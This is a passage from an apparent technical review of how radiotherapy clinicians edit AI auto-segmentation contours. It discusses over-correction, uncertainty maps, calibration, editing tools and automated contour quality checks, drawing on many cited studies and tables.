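Many studies cannot show whether editing improved the AI's masks because they lack one of the three masks needed (unedited, edited and reference). At least six of the 25 studies that Darby and colleagues reviewed had no reference contour. Others do not report a score for the unedited AI contours. In *Impact of deep learning on CT-based organ-at-risk delineation for flank irradiation* (Ding, Maspero and colleagues, 2025), 11 specialists contoured the organs of children with kidney tumours. Edited AI contours agreed better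 with an expert's than hand-drawn ones did (Dice 0.93 versus 0.89). The study gave no score for the unedited contours, so the gain could have come entirely from the model.

*Deep learning based automatic segmentation of the Internal Pudendal Artery* (Balagopal, Dohopolski and colleagues, 2024) gave an early warning about needless edits. This small artery supplies the penis, and sparing it may help preserve sexual function after prostate radiotherapy. Two physicians with no training in contouring the artery edited AI contours for 30 patients, and an experienced physician judged the results.

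The experienced physician considered the corrections unnecessary in 55% of cases, saw no significant change in quality in another 31%, and judged the corrected version better in 14%, or about four patients. The number of contours rated acceptable without changes fell from 26 to 23 after editing, so editing made at least three good contours worse. Still, editing took 4.7 minutes, compared with 10.8 for drawing by hand, and gave better contours. The two physicians were right to start from the AI contour but should have changed it less often. These results are based on one expert's opinion of a structure that few clinics contour.

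A larger, newer study found a similar pattern among junior staff. In *Anatomy-Change-Aware Bidirectional Selective State-Space Memory* (Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), 17 radiation oncologists in Bangladesh contoured 305 chest cases with and without AI. A panel of three oncologists set the reference. The study measured accuracy by intersection over union (IoU), the number of voxels two masks share divided by the number in either. The model's unedited masks scored 0.923.

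| | Juniors (under 10 years' experience) | Seniors (10–15 years) | Experts (20 years or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IoU, drawn by hand | 0.861 | 0.905 | 0.949 |
| IoU, edited AI | 0.925 | 0.949 | 0.970 |
| AI contours accepted without edits | 31% | 41% | 66% |
| Time with AI (minutes) | 31 | 19 | 13 |

The juniors edited the most and spent the most time, but improved the model's average score by only 0.002. Either most of their edits were tiny, or the edits introduced about as much error as they removed. The Dice score between the model's masks and the edited ones would show which, but the study did not report it. Juniors would have done about as well on average by accepting every contour, although a rare but serious error can have little effect on an average.

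The experts' edits improved the contours, but the size of the improvement is hard to reconcile with the acceptance rate. If the experts left 66% of contours untouched, the other 34% must have gained an average of about 0.14 in IoU. Since IoU cannot exceed 1, those contours must have averaged about 0.86 or less before editing. The experts would have had to pick out the worst contours and repair them almost perfectly. The acceptance figure may instead come from a separate rating.

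Juniors also edited more in *BAT-RM* (2026), a study of cervical cancer, changing an average of 1.7 slices per case, compared with 0.9 for seniors and 0.4 for experts. Tumours and clinical target volumes, where the threshold for editing should be lowest, accounted for 73% of all edits.

Editing helped more in the Norwegian head and neck study. Ten people edited the AI contours and raised the average Dice from 0.81 to 0.86, slightly above the 0.85 for hand-drawn contours. Some of them had helped review the reference, which may have favoured their edits. For the muscles that constrict the throat, though, the largest gap from the reference was often smaller before editing than after. Søbstad and colleagues think the model drew the front ends of these muscles better, so some editors had probably removed correct parts.

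### An edit that is needless for one purpose and essential for another

In *Accelerating MRI Colon Volume Measurements and Reducing Inter-Observer Variation through Automatic Segmentation* (Spicer, Lloyd-Brown and colleagues, 2026), two observers corrected AI masks of the colon on MRI scans from a study of digestion. Corrections took 11 minutes per scan on average and raised the whole colon's Dice score against a hand-drawn reference only from 0.89 to 0.90. Agreement on total colon volume did not change.

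Most of that work was unnecessary if only the total volume was needed. But the observers also divided the colon into four regions, a task the model did badly. Editing raised the regional volumes' correlation with the hand-drawn masks from between 0.07 and 0.69 to above 0.94.

This study reports agreement between all three pairs of masks, so the earlier formula can estimate how many edits were right. The model's masks and the corrected ones had a Dice of 0.98. If each mask contained 1,000 voxels, the model would have made 220 errors, the observers would have changed 40 voxels, and 200 errors would have remained. So 30 changes were right and 10 were wrong, an over-correction rate of 25%. This estimate is rough because the published averages are rounded, and the true figure could be anywhere from zero to 50%.

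Many of the 200 remaining errors were probably not worth correcting. The observers had drawn the reference as polygons, which gave it jagged edges, while the model's edges were smooth. A reviewer who reproduced the jagged edges would have scored better without making the measurement more useful.

### How five therapists edited the same software's contours

Staff in the same clinic can edit very differently. The abstract on 195 head and neck patients mentioned earlier, *Individual editing patterns of auto-segmentation in clinical use* (Simões, van der Velden and colleagues, 2026), compared five radiation therapists in Amsterdam. The researchers measured editing by added path length, which they divided by the length of the final outline to make large and small organs comparable.

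For each therapist and each of four structures, the researchers picked the contours with the least, the median and the most editing. All five therapists then judged whether each contour was acceptable, without knowing who had edited it. A therapist could therefore score between 0 and 3 for each structure.

One therapist edited the left parotid gland much less than the others did and received the lowest average score for it, 2.2. Another edited the oral cavity more than the others did and also scored below them, with 2.2. A therapist whose edits to the left submandibular gland varied greatly from place to place received the lowest score of all, 1.8. The therapist with the best ratings scored between 2.8 and 3.0 on every structure.

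The amount of editing was therefore a poor guide to quality, since less editing went with poor parotid contours and more editing went with poor oral cavity contours. Managers could encourage poor contouring if they reward staff for editing less or treat editing as a sign of care.

The results only partly show whether these differences matched what each therapist considered acceptable. One therapist consistently rated colleagues' contours lower and confirmed in a questionnaire that they took a critical approach. If all five had followed their own standards, each should have rated their own contours higher than their colleagues', but the abstract does not report that comparison. With three contours per therapist and structure, one unusual patient could also change a score considerably.

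### Why people edit too much

Personal style explains some needless edits. One of the colon observers consistently included edge voxels that were only partly filled by colon, and the other did not. Both choices are defensible, but if the observers corrected each other's masks, they could move the same edge back and forth indefinitely. A written rule on whether to include these voxels would prevent that.

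Clinicians also repeat edits when the model's training data differ from local protocol, as they probably did for the brainstem's lower border in Norway. If nearly every patient needs the same edit, the clinic should ask the vendor for a different setting or use a script to make the change. If the difference does not affect treatment, changing the protocol may be easier.

Some reviewers may feel they have to change a contour to show they checked it. Others may distrust the software after one bad case and redraw contours that are fine. None of these studies measured either motive.

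A department could test whether reviewers edit because they feel they should by presenting a few expert-approved contours as AI output. Any changes to these contours could not be corrections of model errors. To test for distrust, the department could compare a reviewer's edits before and after a gross model failure. If the model's contours are as accurate as before but the reviewer changes more of them, the failure has probably reduced trust too far. The Cyprus radiographer's editing rose sharply within ten days of feedback, which shows how quickly such a change can happen, whether or not it is justified.

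Once clinicians start editing a mask, they also tend to edit more of it, as they did in the Amsterdam cervical cancer sessions. Showing reviewers where the model is unsure may limit this. In *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to auto-segmentation* (2025), three oncologists' median editing time fell by 14% to 33% when they saw an uncertainty map.

### When the scan does not tell the whole story

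Some edits that look needless or wrong make sense to someone who has read the patient's file. The most critical of the five Amsterdam therapists relied on the tumour's location and possible surgery when a contour was hard to judge. The model may not have that information, and a researcher comparing outlines may not either.

*Edge roughness quantifies impact of physician variation on training and performance* shows how clinical context can affect a contour. Among eight radiation oncologists, the median length of the oesophagus contour ranged from 12.0 to 21.3 cm, partly because of personal style. But in high-precision treatments with a few large doses, oncologists often contour only the slices beside the tumour, because the main limit for the oesophagus is its maximum dose. Deleting half of the model's oesophagus contour would then look like a serious error when measured by Dice, but it would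 not change the maximum dose if the deleted part received little radiation. The same deletion would be harmful if the plan had to limit the mean dose to the whole organ.

In *Monitoring Variations in the Use of Automated Contouring Software*, Nealon, Han and Kry (2024) traced unusual edits to causes including software errors, automation bias and unexpected clinical uses. An unusual edit is therefore a reason to ask the reviewer what happened, not proof of a mistake.

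When researchers measure over-correction, the experts who draw the reference need the same clinical information as the reviewer. If they draw it from the scan alone, a reviewer who correctly extends a target because of a surgeon's note will appear to have added errors. In routine work, reviewers could choose a brief reason for each large edit, such as "surgery" or "local protocol", which would make later checks much easier to interpret.

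### How editing tools change the cost of an edit

A brush changes only the slice the reviewer is working on. This makes its effects easy to predict, but an error that runs through ten slices takes ten edits. If the reviewer skips a slice, the contour has a sudden step there.

Interpolation is faster than drawing every slice by hand, because the reviewer contours only some slices and the software fills in those between them. In an older experiment in Toulouse, five physicians used this tool to contour three brain tumours, choosing on each slice whether to interpolate or draw by hand. On the slices analysed, they interpolated 136 contours and drew 144.

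| | Drawn by hand | Interpolated |
|---|---|---|
| Average overlap between physicians (1 is identical) | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Share of contours later corrected | 47% | 48% |

Interpolation saved 6.1 seconds per slice in one patient and 9.8 in another, but no significant time in the third. The average distance between physicians' contours fell by only 0.2 to 0.5 mm, which is small compared with the usual planning margin of 3 to 5 mm. The researchers had no reference for checking accuracy, and the physicians may have chosen interpolation for easier slices.

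The physicians returned to every contour they had drawn by hand but never returned to 15% of the interpolated ones. They had looked at that 15% for an average of only 0.6 seconds. One physician accounted for more than half of these contours, so this may reflect a personal habit more than an effect of the tool.

Interpolation is harder to use on an AI mask because every slice already has a contour. *Nth Slice Eraser* (Karnwal, Chau and colleagues, 2024) describes a script for a widely used planning system. The script clears the contours from slices at regular intervals so that the reviewer can correct the remaining ones and interpolate between them. The researchers expect this to save time but did not measure it.

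The script clears and interpolates slices across the whole structure, so it can also erase good contours. If a liver mask covers 40 slices and eight are wrong, keeping one slice in four clears 30 slices, about 24 of which were correct. Interpolation may make those slightly worse. The researchers plan to let users limit the script to part of an organ and keep a copy of the original, which would reduce this risk.

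### Tools that redraw a region from a few strokes

Newer tools let the reviewer mark tissue to add to or remove from the mask, and a neural network then redraws it. One stroke can correct many slices, but it can also change parts of the mask the reviewer is not looking at.

*Multi-Metric Clinical Validation of an Auto-Contour Refinement Tool* (Scharn, 2026) describes a test of such a tool in Leiden with six students who were not expert contourers. The students could see the correct outline as they worked, so the experiment tested the tool and not their judgement.

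In one patient, the model had included too much tissue on one side of a throat tumour. A single stroke raised Dice from 0.73 to between 0.86 and 0.87, depending on the user. In another patient, the tumour surrounded an air cavity and appeared as two separate parts on the slice. The users marked the missing part, and the tool added it but also removed correctly segmented tissue. Dice fell from 0.86 to about 0.76 for all six users. Their strokes were reasonable and the tool responded almost identically to each, so more careful drawing would probably not have helped.

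The first stroke also changed the mask far from where it was drawn. More than ten slices (about 1 cm) away, the masks before and after the stroke had a Dice of only about 0.6 in both patients. In the first patient, most of the improvement came from these distant changes. After the first few strokes, each new stroke mostly changed the area near it.

The users then edited complete tumours in six patients, once with this tool and once with an ordinary brush. Scharn excluded one user from the analysis.

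| | Redrawing tool | Brush |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the total improvement made in the first 5% of the session | 27% | 6% |
| Average final Dice | 0.930 | 0.948 |

The redrawing tool improved the mask faster at first and needed fewer strokes, but the brush gave a more accurate final mask. Later strokes with the redrawing tool sometimes made the mask worse, especially at the top and bottom of the tumour, near air cavities and where dental implants distorted the scan. A sensible approach is to use the redrawing tool for large errors and then switch to a brush for the details.

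Reviewers also need to check the whole mask after a redraw, including slices they already approved. Software can make this easier by highlighting every voxel that changed. *MISeg-Agent* (2026) describes a tool that shows users the redrawn mask before they accept it. The tool applies all approved points together, because their combined effect can differ from the effect of each point alone. If the result is worse, the user can reject it and keep the previous mask.

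## Showing the reviewer where the model is unsure

Faster editing tools help only after a reviewer has found an error. An uncertainty map is a colour overlay that shows how unsure the model is about each voxel, so the reviewer can focus on the doubtful parts of a mask. Researchers have many ways to compute these maps but have seldom tested them with the clinicians who would use them.

### How software makes an uncertainty map

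A segmentation network gives each voxel a probability between 0 and 1 of belonging to the structure. The software usually includes the voxel in the mask if the probability is above 0.5. Measuring how stable that probability is requires several predictions for the same voxel.

A segmentation tool can estimate its uncertainty with an ensemble, which is a set of networks trained on slightly different data. Another method, Monte Carlo dropout, runs one network repeatedly and switches off a random part of it each time. *Confidence is Not Reliability* (Wong, Sarikaya and colleagues, 2026) used 20 such passes on the MRI scans of 126 patients with brain tumours. Repeated passes take longer. In *Trustworthy Medical Segmentation* (Kaliaperumal and Kaliaperumal, 2026), 30 passes took about 0.4 seconds per slice on a computer without a graphics processor, compared with 0.011 seconds for one.

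The software then calculates how much the predictions for each voxel vary, often as a standard deviation, and turns the result into a colour, typically from blue (low) to red (high).

The spread of the models' predictions measures how well they agree, not how accurate they are. Suppose eight of ten models give a voxel a probability of 0.9 and two give 0.4. The average is 0.8, so the voxel goes into the mask, and the standard deviation is about 0.21. Now suppose all ten give 0.95 to a voxel outside the organ. The standard deviation is zero, so the uncertainty map shows the voxel as certain although every model is wrong.

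A typical uncertainty map shows high confidence in the middle of the structure and lower confidence towards the edge, as in an example from *Fully automated segmentation of clinical target volume in cervical cancer* (2022). Reviewers already know that edges are difficult, so an even band of uncertainty around the whole organ adds little. The map becomes useful when it shows that some parts of the edge are more uncertain than others.

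### Ambiguous images and unfamiliar patients

Sometimes a model is unsure because the scan does not show where the edge is. More training data would not remove this uncertainty, which is called aleatoric. A model can also be unsure because the patient is unlike those in its training data, for example if they have a stent or a prosthesis. More training data can reduce this uncertainty, which is called epistemic.

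Wong and colleagues separate the two with entropy, which measures how undecided a probability is. With logarithms to base 2, entropy is 0 for a probability of 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 1 at a probability of 0.5:

Entropy of p = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

Total uncertainty = entropy of the average probability

Image ambiguity = average entropy of the individual probabilities

Knowledge gap = total uncertainty − image ambiguity

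| Ten predictions for one voxel | Standard deviation | Total uncertainty | Image ambiguity | Knowledge gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight of 0.9, two of 0.4 | 0.21 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.15 |
| All 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Five of 0.05, five of 0.95 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| All 0.95 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

When all ten models give a probability of 0.5, a map of total uncertainty shows its maximum value, but a map of standard deviation shows zero. Reviewers therefore need to know which quantity the colours represent. None of the four measures strongly flags an error that all the models share.

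### Testing whether the probabilities are right

A model's probabilities are well calibrated if they match how often the model is right. For example, about 70% of the voxels with a probability near 0.7 should belong to the structure. Calibrated reliance is a separate concept that describes the reviewer.

*Average Calibration Losses for Reliable Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* (Barfoot, Garcia-Peraza-Herrera and colleagues, 2025) explains the usual test of calibration. Researchers group voxels by predicted probability, then compare each group's average probability with the share of its voxels that belong to the structure. They plot the results as a reliability diagram. Like Dice, the test needs reference contours, so it works only on past cases.

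Researchers often reduce the diagram to a single number. The expected calibration error averages the gaps between each group's average predicted probability and the fraction of its voxels that belong to the organ, giving more weight to groups with more voxels. The average calibration error weights all groups equally. Suppose 9,000 voxels have an average probability of 0.98, and 97% of them belong to the organ. Another 1,000 voxels, mostly near the edge, have an average probability of 0.60, but only 35% belong. The expected calibration error is 0.034, because the first group gets 90% of the weight. The average calibration error is 0.13, and the largest gap, in the second group, is 0.25.

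Barfoot and colleagues report that segmentation networks are often overconfident, especially when trained on little data. A common remedy, temperature scaling, makes all the probabilities less extreme after training, but it applies the same adjustment to every patient. Barfoot and colleagues instead trained networks to reduce the calibration error directly. This improved calibration on four public datasets, but the version with the largest improvement often made the masks less accurate.

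*CARD* (2026) explains that good calibration and a useful spread among an ensemble's predictions are different properties. The models in an ensemble can all give nearly the same probability even when it is far too high.

Researchers also test whether uncertainty is higher where the model is wrong. In Wong and colleagues' study, a randomly chosen wrong voxel was more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one about 98% of the time, for both networks tested. But most of the highlighted voxels may still be right, because errors are rare. Suppose 1% of 100,000 voxels are wrong, and a map highlights 90% of the wrong voxels and 10% of the right ones. It highlights 900 wrong voxels and 9,900 right ones, so about 8% of the highlighted voxels need correcting. Mody, Chaves-de-Plaza and colleagues trained a network for head and neck scans to match its uncertainty to its errors, and the main benefit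 was fewer of these false alarms.

A good overall score can also hide a failure in one part of a tumour. Wong and colleagues' weaker network had an average Dice of 0.71 on enhancing tumour, the part that takes up contrast agent, but its uncertainty there was close to zero in every patient, and was as low for masks with a Dice below 0.6 as for accurate ones. The researchers also report an expected calibration error of 0.915 for this region, which is hard to reconcile with the Dice score. If the calibration error were that large, most of the voxels in the calculation would be wrong, and the overall Dice could not exceed about 0.3. The uniformly low uncertainty is still a reason to test each region separately.

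### The Lund prostate study

Rogowski, Svalkvist and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to MRI-based auto-segmentation*, tested how an uncertainty map changes the way clinicians correct masks. The scans came from Skåne University Hospital in Lund, Sweden, including training scans from 434 earlier prostate cancer patients. For both the prostate target and the rectum, the researchers trained ten versions of a network, each on a different 90% of the data. They averaged the ten predictions to produce the mask and used their standard deviation as the uncertainty map. The map appeared in the hospital's usual planning software, coloured from blue at 0 to red at 0.5 on the same scale for every patient.

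Four oncologists with 7 to 18 years of contouring experience edited the masks of 35 new patients without the map. At least four weeks later, they started again from the same unedited masks with the map, and could adjust how strongly it showed over the scan.

| Oncologist | Median time per patient without the map | Reduction with the map |
|---|---|---|
| B | 7 minutes (own estimate) | None (same estimate) |
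| C | 4.5 minutes | 0.7 minutes (15%) |
| D | 7.0 minutes | 1.0 minute (14%) |
| E | 6.0 minutes | 2.0 minutes (33%) |

All four oncologists changed fewer voxels of the prostate target in the second round. The number of edited voxels fell most, by half, in the regions with the lowest uncertainty (0 to 0.1). The main effect of the uncertainty map seemed to be that oncologists left alone the regions where the model was confident, although the researchers had expected it to draw attention to uncertain regions. There was no clear trend for the rectum.

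The model's masks were already good. Even in the first round, each oncologist's edited masks had a median Dice of at least 0.97 with the model's. Oncologist B made the largest change to a prostate contour between rounds, raising the edited mask's Dice with the model's from 0.91 to 0.98 for one patient. In another patient, oncologist E extended the rectum into a highly uncertain region that they had left out before, so an uncertainty map can prompt an edit as well as discourage one.

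The oncologists' opinions did not always match their behaviour. Three found the map helpful. Oncologist D did not, and became less confident in the final contours of both structures. Even so, Oncologist D worked faster with the map and changed less of the prostate target. As a group, the oncologists were slightly less confident in their prostate contours with the map, although they had edited them less.

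### Why less editing does not prove better reliance

The researchers compared the edited masks with the model's masks and with each other, but not with an independent reference. They therefore could not tell whether the edits that disappeared when reviewers had the map were unnecessary or corrected real errors. If those edits corrected real errors, the map increased under-correction.

The oncologists also always saw the map in the second round, which used the same patients as the first. Familiarity could have made them faster or less inclined to edit, and no comparison group repeated the task without a map. With only four oncologists, one person's habits could affect the results considerably.

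Independent experts could still help fill the largest gap by contouring the same 35 patients. All the edited contours from both rounds are available on request in the *LUND-PROBE* dataset, so researchers could then calculate under-correction and over-correction for each oncologist, with and without the map, in confident and uncertain regions.

A newer study shows that repetition can have a strong effect. In *Impact of uncertainty maps on manual editing of rectal cancer segmentation*, Maruccio, Simões and colleagues (2026) asked six clinicians to edit the clinical target volumes of ten rectal cancer patients in two sessions, two months apart. In each session, every clinician saw five patients with an uncertainty map and five without, and the researchers balanced the order.

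The contours and maps were simulated. Five experts had contoured each patient by hand. The researchers picked one of the five contours at random as the "AI" contour and used the differences among the five as the map. They told the clinicians that an AI model had produced both.

| Median editing time per patient | Minutes |
|---|---|
| With the map | 4.2 |
| Without the map | 4.1 |
| First session | 6.2 |
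| Second session | 3.4 |

These times, from the study's abstract in ESTRO's congress book, fell by 45% from the first session to the second but show no benefit from the map. The amount of editing also fell, by more than half, and was similar with and without the map. Repetition could therefore explain all of the time saved in Lund. It explains the pattern of edits less well, because familiarity should also have reduced edits to the rectum.

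The clinicians did not trust the maps much and used them mainly to confirm what they already thought. In interviews, they said workload, mood, memory and anchoring influenced their editing more than the maps did. Some thought maps might help more with poor contours.

Editing times in the rectal study varied widely, so it could have missed a small reduction. Its maps showed where experts disagree, and its contours came from experts, so it did not test whether a map helps clinicians find a model's gross errors.

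### Comparing displays

The Lund oncologists saw a continuous colour scale, but clinicians say they prefer other displays. In *Quantifying and visualising uncertainty in deep learning-based segmentation for radiation therapy*, Huet-Dastarac, van Acht and colleagues (2024) had 16 oncologists and radiation therapists at four Dutch and Belgian hospitals score each of ten mock-up displays from 0 to 5.

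| Display | Average overall score |
|---|---|
| Contour in green where the model is confident and red where it is not | 3.87 |
| One green or red light for the whole organ | 3.23 |
| Contour coloured on a continuous scale | 3.20 |
| Continuous colour map of the contour and the area around it | 3.11 |
| One percentage per slice | 1.77 |
| One percentage for the whole organ | 1.73 |

Many participants said they had a "binary mind" and wanted to know whether to check something. They worried that colleagues would interpret the same percentage differently unless everyone agreed on a cut-off. Participants in several hospitals suggested combining a single light for each organ with a contour that shows where the problem is if the light is red. This would suit online adaptive treatment, where there is little time to inspect every organ.

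Some participants thought adding dose information would clutter the screen, and others thought it would help them ignore errors that could not affect treatment. One suggestion was to keep the light green when the model is unsure but an edit would not change the dose. This would bring the display closer to the editing rule described earlier, since it would reflect the benefit of an edit as well as the chance that the model is wrong.

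A yes/no highlight is easy to read, but someone has to choose the uncertainty cut-off. Eek, van Aalst and colleagues (2026), in *Potential of semi-automated uncertainty-guided segmentation to reduce editing effort*, simulated the effect of this choice in ten prostate cancer patients. In every voxel above the cut-off, they replaced the model's label with the one from a manual contour, as if a perfect reviewer had corrected only the highlighted regions.

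With a cut-off of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, the average Dice rose from 0.80 to 0.87. If the masks stayed about the same size, the simulated reviewer corrected only about a third of the wrong voxels. Half of the outline that had needed redrawing still did, and about half of the error in the target dose remained. With lower cut-offs, the reviewer corrected more errors but had more to check. Real reviewers would probably do worse than the simulation in the highlighted regions, but they might also notice errors elsewhere.

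A probability map shows how likely each voxel is to belong to the tumour. The model is equally certain at probabilities of 0.02 and 0.98, but the map shows them at opposite ends of the colour scale. De Biase, Ziegfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Probability maps for deep learning based head and neck tumor segmentation*, had nine experts try a version with a slider. The slider sets the minimum probability for including a voxel in the contour, so a cut-off of 0.3 gives a larger contour than 0.7. The experts found the map intuitive, preferred rainbow colours and liked using the slider to get a starting contour.

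Some networks can also generate several complete, plausible contours for the same scan, which can reveal choices that a voxel map does not show. For example, if a model is unsure whether to include the seminal vesicles in a prostate target, a map may colour the whole region as uncertain, whereas two contours would show the target with and without them. Most of the clinicians Huet-Dastarac and colleagues interviewed wanted to see such alternatives for whole structures. However, a reviewer who picks the best of three contours may not notice that all three omit the same lymph node.

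### Errors in regions that look certain

If an uncertainty map leads reviewers to check confident regions less carefully, its value depends on how many of the model's errors fall in the regions it highlights. Suppose reviewers find 70% of all errors without a map, but with one they find 90% of the errors in highlighted regions and 20% of those elsewhere. The map then helps them find more errors overall only if more than about 71% of the errors are in highlighted regions.

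| Share of errors that the map highlights | Share of all errors found with the map |
|---|---|
| 90% | 83% |
| 71% | 70% |
| 50% | 55% |

Under these assumptions, the map helps only if it highlights more than about 71% of the errors. Below that, reviewers would find more errors without it. Errors that could compromise treatment should also count for more than harmless ones, so a clinic should check both how many errors its map misses and which ones.

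Models are most likely to share an error when it comes from their training data. If the training contours all end the spinal cord at a level that differs from the local protocol, every model in an ensemble can make the same mistake. Rogowski and colleagues warn that a map may then increase confidence in a badly placed boundary. This was less likely in Lund because their models were trained on contours drawn at the same hospital. One of the Lund oncologists also worried that inexperienced colleagues might hesitate to make necessary edits outside the coloured area.

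Missed lesions pose a similar problem. Earlier work on multiple sclerosis, which Wong and colleagues cite, found the highest uncertainty in small lesions and at lesion borders, so an uncertainty map may draw attention to a lesion that the model only partly detected. But if every prediction gives the lesion a probability near zero, the map will not mark it.

An overconfident model's uncertainty map can still be useful if it highlights the right regions. In *Clinical assessment of deep learning-based uncertainty maps in lung cancer segmentation*, Maruccio, Eppinga and colleagues found that maps from such a model identified lung tumour contours that were too large or too small. Reviewers therefore have more reason to recheck a highlighted region than to skip checking an unmarked one.

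### Poor scans

Uncertainty should rise when a scan is noisy, blurred or unlike the training data. Kaliaperumal and Kaliaperumal tested this by adding eight kinds of degradation, at five levels, to simulated brain MRI scans. Without degradation, their better network outlined tumours almost perfectly, with a Dice of 0.990. Dice was still 0.986 at the second level of noise but fell to 0.089 under severe noise.

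Uncertainty rose as the scans got worse, but it was only loosely related to the errors. At the middle noise level, the correlation between a slice's average uncertainty and its error was 0.53, so uncertainty accounted for about 28% of the variation in error. A failed slice had higher uncertainty than a successful one about 84% of the time. Uncertainty would therefore help flag slices for review, but the absence of a flag would not make a slice safe to accept. The simulated tumours were also easier to outline than real ones, and the researchers did not test unfamiliar anatomy.

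### Measuring errors caught

None of these studies of contouring displays measured whether clinicians caught more errors, and clinicians' preferences are a poor substitute for that measurement. In Tang, Lai and colleagues (2023), *Impact of different artificial intelligence user interfaces on lung nodule and mass detection*, ten radiologists looked for lung nodules on chest X-rays with three AI displays. The display affected how well they did, but they did not do best with the one they preferred. This was a detection task, so it does not show which contour display works best.

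Showing certainty can also raise trust directly. ESR's *Radiologists' performance improved by algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures* describes a mammography study in which radiologists' trust in an AI classification depended mainly on how certain it appeared and whether its heatmap was plausible. The added trust helps only if the displayed certainty is justified.

A better test would give reviewers masks with known errors, some in regions the uncertainty map marks as certain and some in regions it marks as doubtful. Each reviewer would see half of the patients with the map and half without, in a balanced order and with no patient repeated. The errors should be the model's own, identified with an independent reference, because a map made for the original mask might not match errors that researchers added by hand. The study should report detection rates separately for the two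 kinds of region, because a gain in doubtful regions could hide a loss in certain ones.

Reviewers may also need to learn when the map fails. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 members of the British public AI classifications of skin lesions, each with a reliability score. Some participants first learned that slightly rotating or blurring an image could greatly change the output. This was the only type of introduction that reliably affected how well participants' trust in individual predictions matched the AI's performance. Participants' judgement did not steadily improve over the 15 cases. Clinicians know far more about their scans, but they too may not discover where a map fails just by using it. Examples from their own clinic of errors that the map marked as certain would show them what to look for.

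## Using automatic checks to choose what to review

Automatic checks sort whole masks or single slices into those that look acceptable and those that need attention, so staff can choose what to open first. An uncertainty map, by contrast, guides a reviewer within a mask that is already open. According to *AI in Proton Therapy Treatment Planning*, contour checking still relies heavily on human review.

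### Rules about shape, volume and position

The simplest checks compare a new mask with good masks of the same organ from earlier patients. Software measures features such as volume, length and position, then calculates how unusual each one is:

Distance from normal = |feature − average in good masks| ÷ standard deviation in good masks

If good masks of a salivary gland average 30 cm³ with a standard deviation of 8 cm³, a mask of 6 cm³ is three standard deviations below the average, and an automatic check would probably flag it.

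In *Knowledge-based quality assurance of a comprehensive set of organ at risk contours*, Brooks, Tryggestad and colleagues (2024) built an automatic check for 42 head and neck organs at the Mayo Clinic. The most accurate version on their test set evaluates all of a mask's features together, because its volume and length can each be normal while their combination is unusual. It also counts disconnected pieces and measures the gap or overlap between neighbouring organs.

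A physicist had put errors into 37 of the 2,042 contours in the test set. The check found 33 of them but also flagged 186 good contours, so only 15% of the flagged contours were bad. The undetected errors included missing pieces of organs that scans often cut off, such as the lungs, and boundary errors that were small relative to the organ. Some false alarms came from accurate contours in patients with unusual anatomy. Rules of this kind detect masks that look abnormal, so they can miss a mask of normal size and shape that doesn't fit the patient.

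### Comparison with a second model

Another check is to run a second model on the same scan and calculate the Dice score between the two masks. Low agreement means that at least one mask is wrong. In *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024), agreement between several models' masks consistently detected failures better than the other methods tested.

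Two models can also agree on the same mistake. In *Cross-Model Agreement as a Deployment-Time Reliability Signal for Automatic Polyp Segmentation*, Gupta and Singla (2026) used 1,223 colonoscopy images to examine how much the choice of second model matters. The percentages show how often a failed mask had lower agreement than a successful one, where 50% is chance.

| Second model | All images | Without empty masks |
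|---|---|---|
| Different design, trained separately | 96% | 88% |
| Same design, trained separately | 92% | 78% |
| Different design, but guided by a box around the first model's mask | 86% | – |

The third model did worst because its output depended on the mask it was supposed to check. Empty masks are easy to spot, so the lower figures in the last column better reflect performance on difficult cases. Polyp images are photographs, so the percentages may differ for CT or MRI.

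*Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* (Oliveira-Stahl, Schroder and colleagues, 2026) compared two neural networks and an atlas-based tool on brain MRI. Disagreement between the three methods identified gross failures and also rose when patients had moved during the scan.

In *A dual-layer quality assurance approach leveraging dose prediction for efficient review*, Poel, Kamath and colleagues (2025) tested a check that combines a second model with the predicted dose. They altered 507 contours of brain organs by hand, and 180 of the altered contours met their criteria for needing review. The check flagged 317 contours, including 173 of the 180. The seven it missed included an optic nerve and a cochlea. It flagged so many partly because it can flag an organ close to its dose limit even if the contour is right.

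### Predicted accuracy scores and error detectors

A network trained on earlier masks with known Dice scores can also estimate a new mask's Dice score without a reference mask. In *Medical Image Segmentation Is Now Just Another Coding Task* (2026), AI agents built such estimators and used them while revising their own masks. The estimates ranked masks from different patients well, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.88 with the true order, but the correlation was only 0.25 when ranking alternative masks for the same patient.

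A score like this could help a department decide which patient's mask to review first, but it would not reliably show whether an edit had improved the mask. It also gave the agents little help. They rescued 11 of 38 failed masks with the estimator, 10 without it, and 36 when given the true Dice.

Learned error detectors mark the slices or pixels that are probably wrong, but someone still has to set the threshold for a warning. *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control* (Paul, Shovo and Lee, 2026) shows how a single threshold can mislead. Most wrong pixels lie close to the outline, so a detector can meet its overall target by finding those while missing errors elsewhere, such as an omitted part of a lesion. On skin and breast ultrasound images, the paper's detector met its target but missed 32% and 36% of the errors away from the outline.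 Using separate thresholds near the outline and away from it cut this to 19% and 21%, but increased the highlighted share of the image by 1.6 and 4.9 percentage points.

These thresholds failed on skin images from another source until the researchers reset them using 100 images from that source. A clinic should therefore expect to recalibrate a detector using images from its own patients.

### A multi-organ checker for online adaptive radiotherapy

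Automatic checks could save the most time while a patient is on the treatment table. Yan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-based multi-organ contour quality assurance with uncertainty estimation*, trained a network to label each slice of a contour "acceptable" or "revision required". The network covers the prostate and six organs at risk on MRI and takes about 13 milliseconds per slice. The team used scans from 311 patients in Texas and kept 31 of those patients' scans for testing.

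| | Bad slices flagged | Good slices wrongly flagged (calculated from the published results) |
|---|---|---|
| Prostate | 97.3% | 16% |
| Rectum | 96.5% | 6% |
| Bladder | 96.9% | 10% |
| Heads of the femurs | 97.8% | 10% |
| Urethra | 98.4% | 14% |
| Penile bulb | 96.8% | 17% |
| Cauda equina (nerves below the spinal cord) | 95.2% | 6% |
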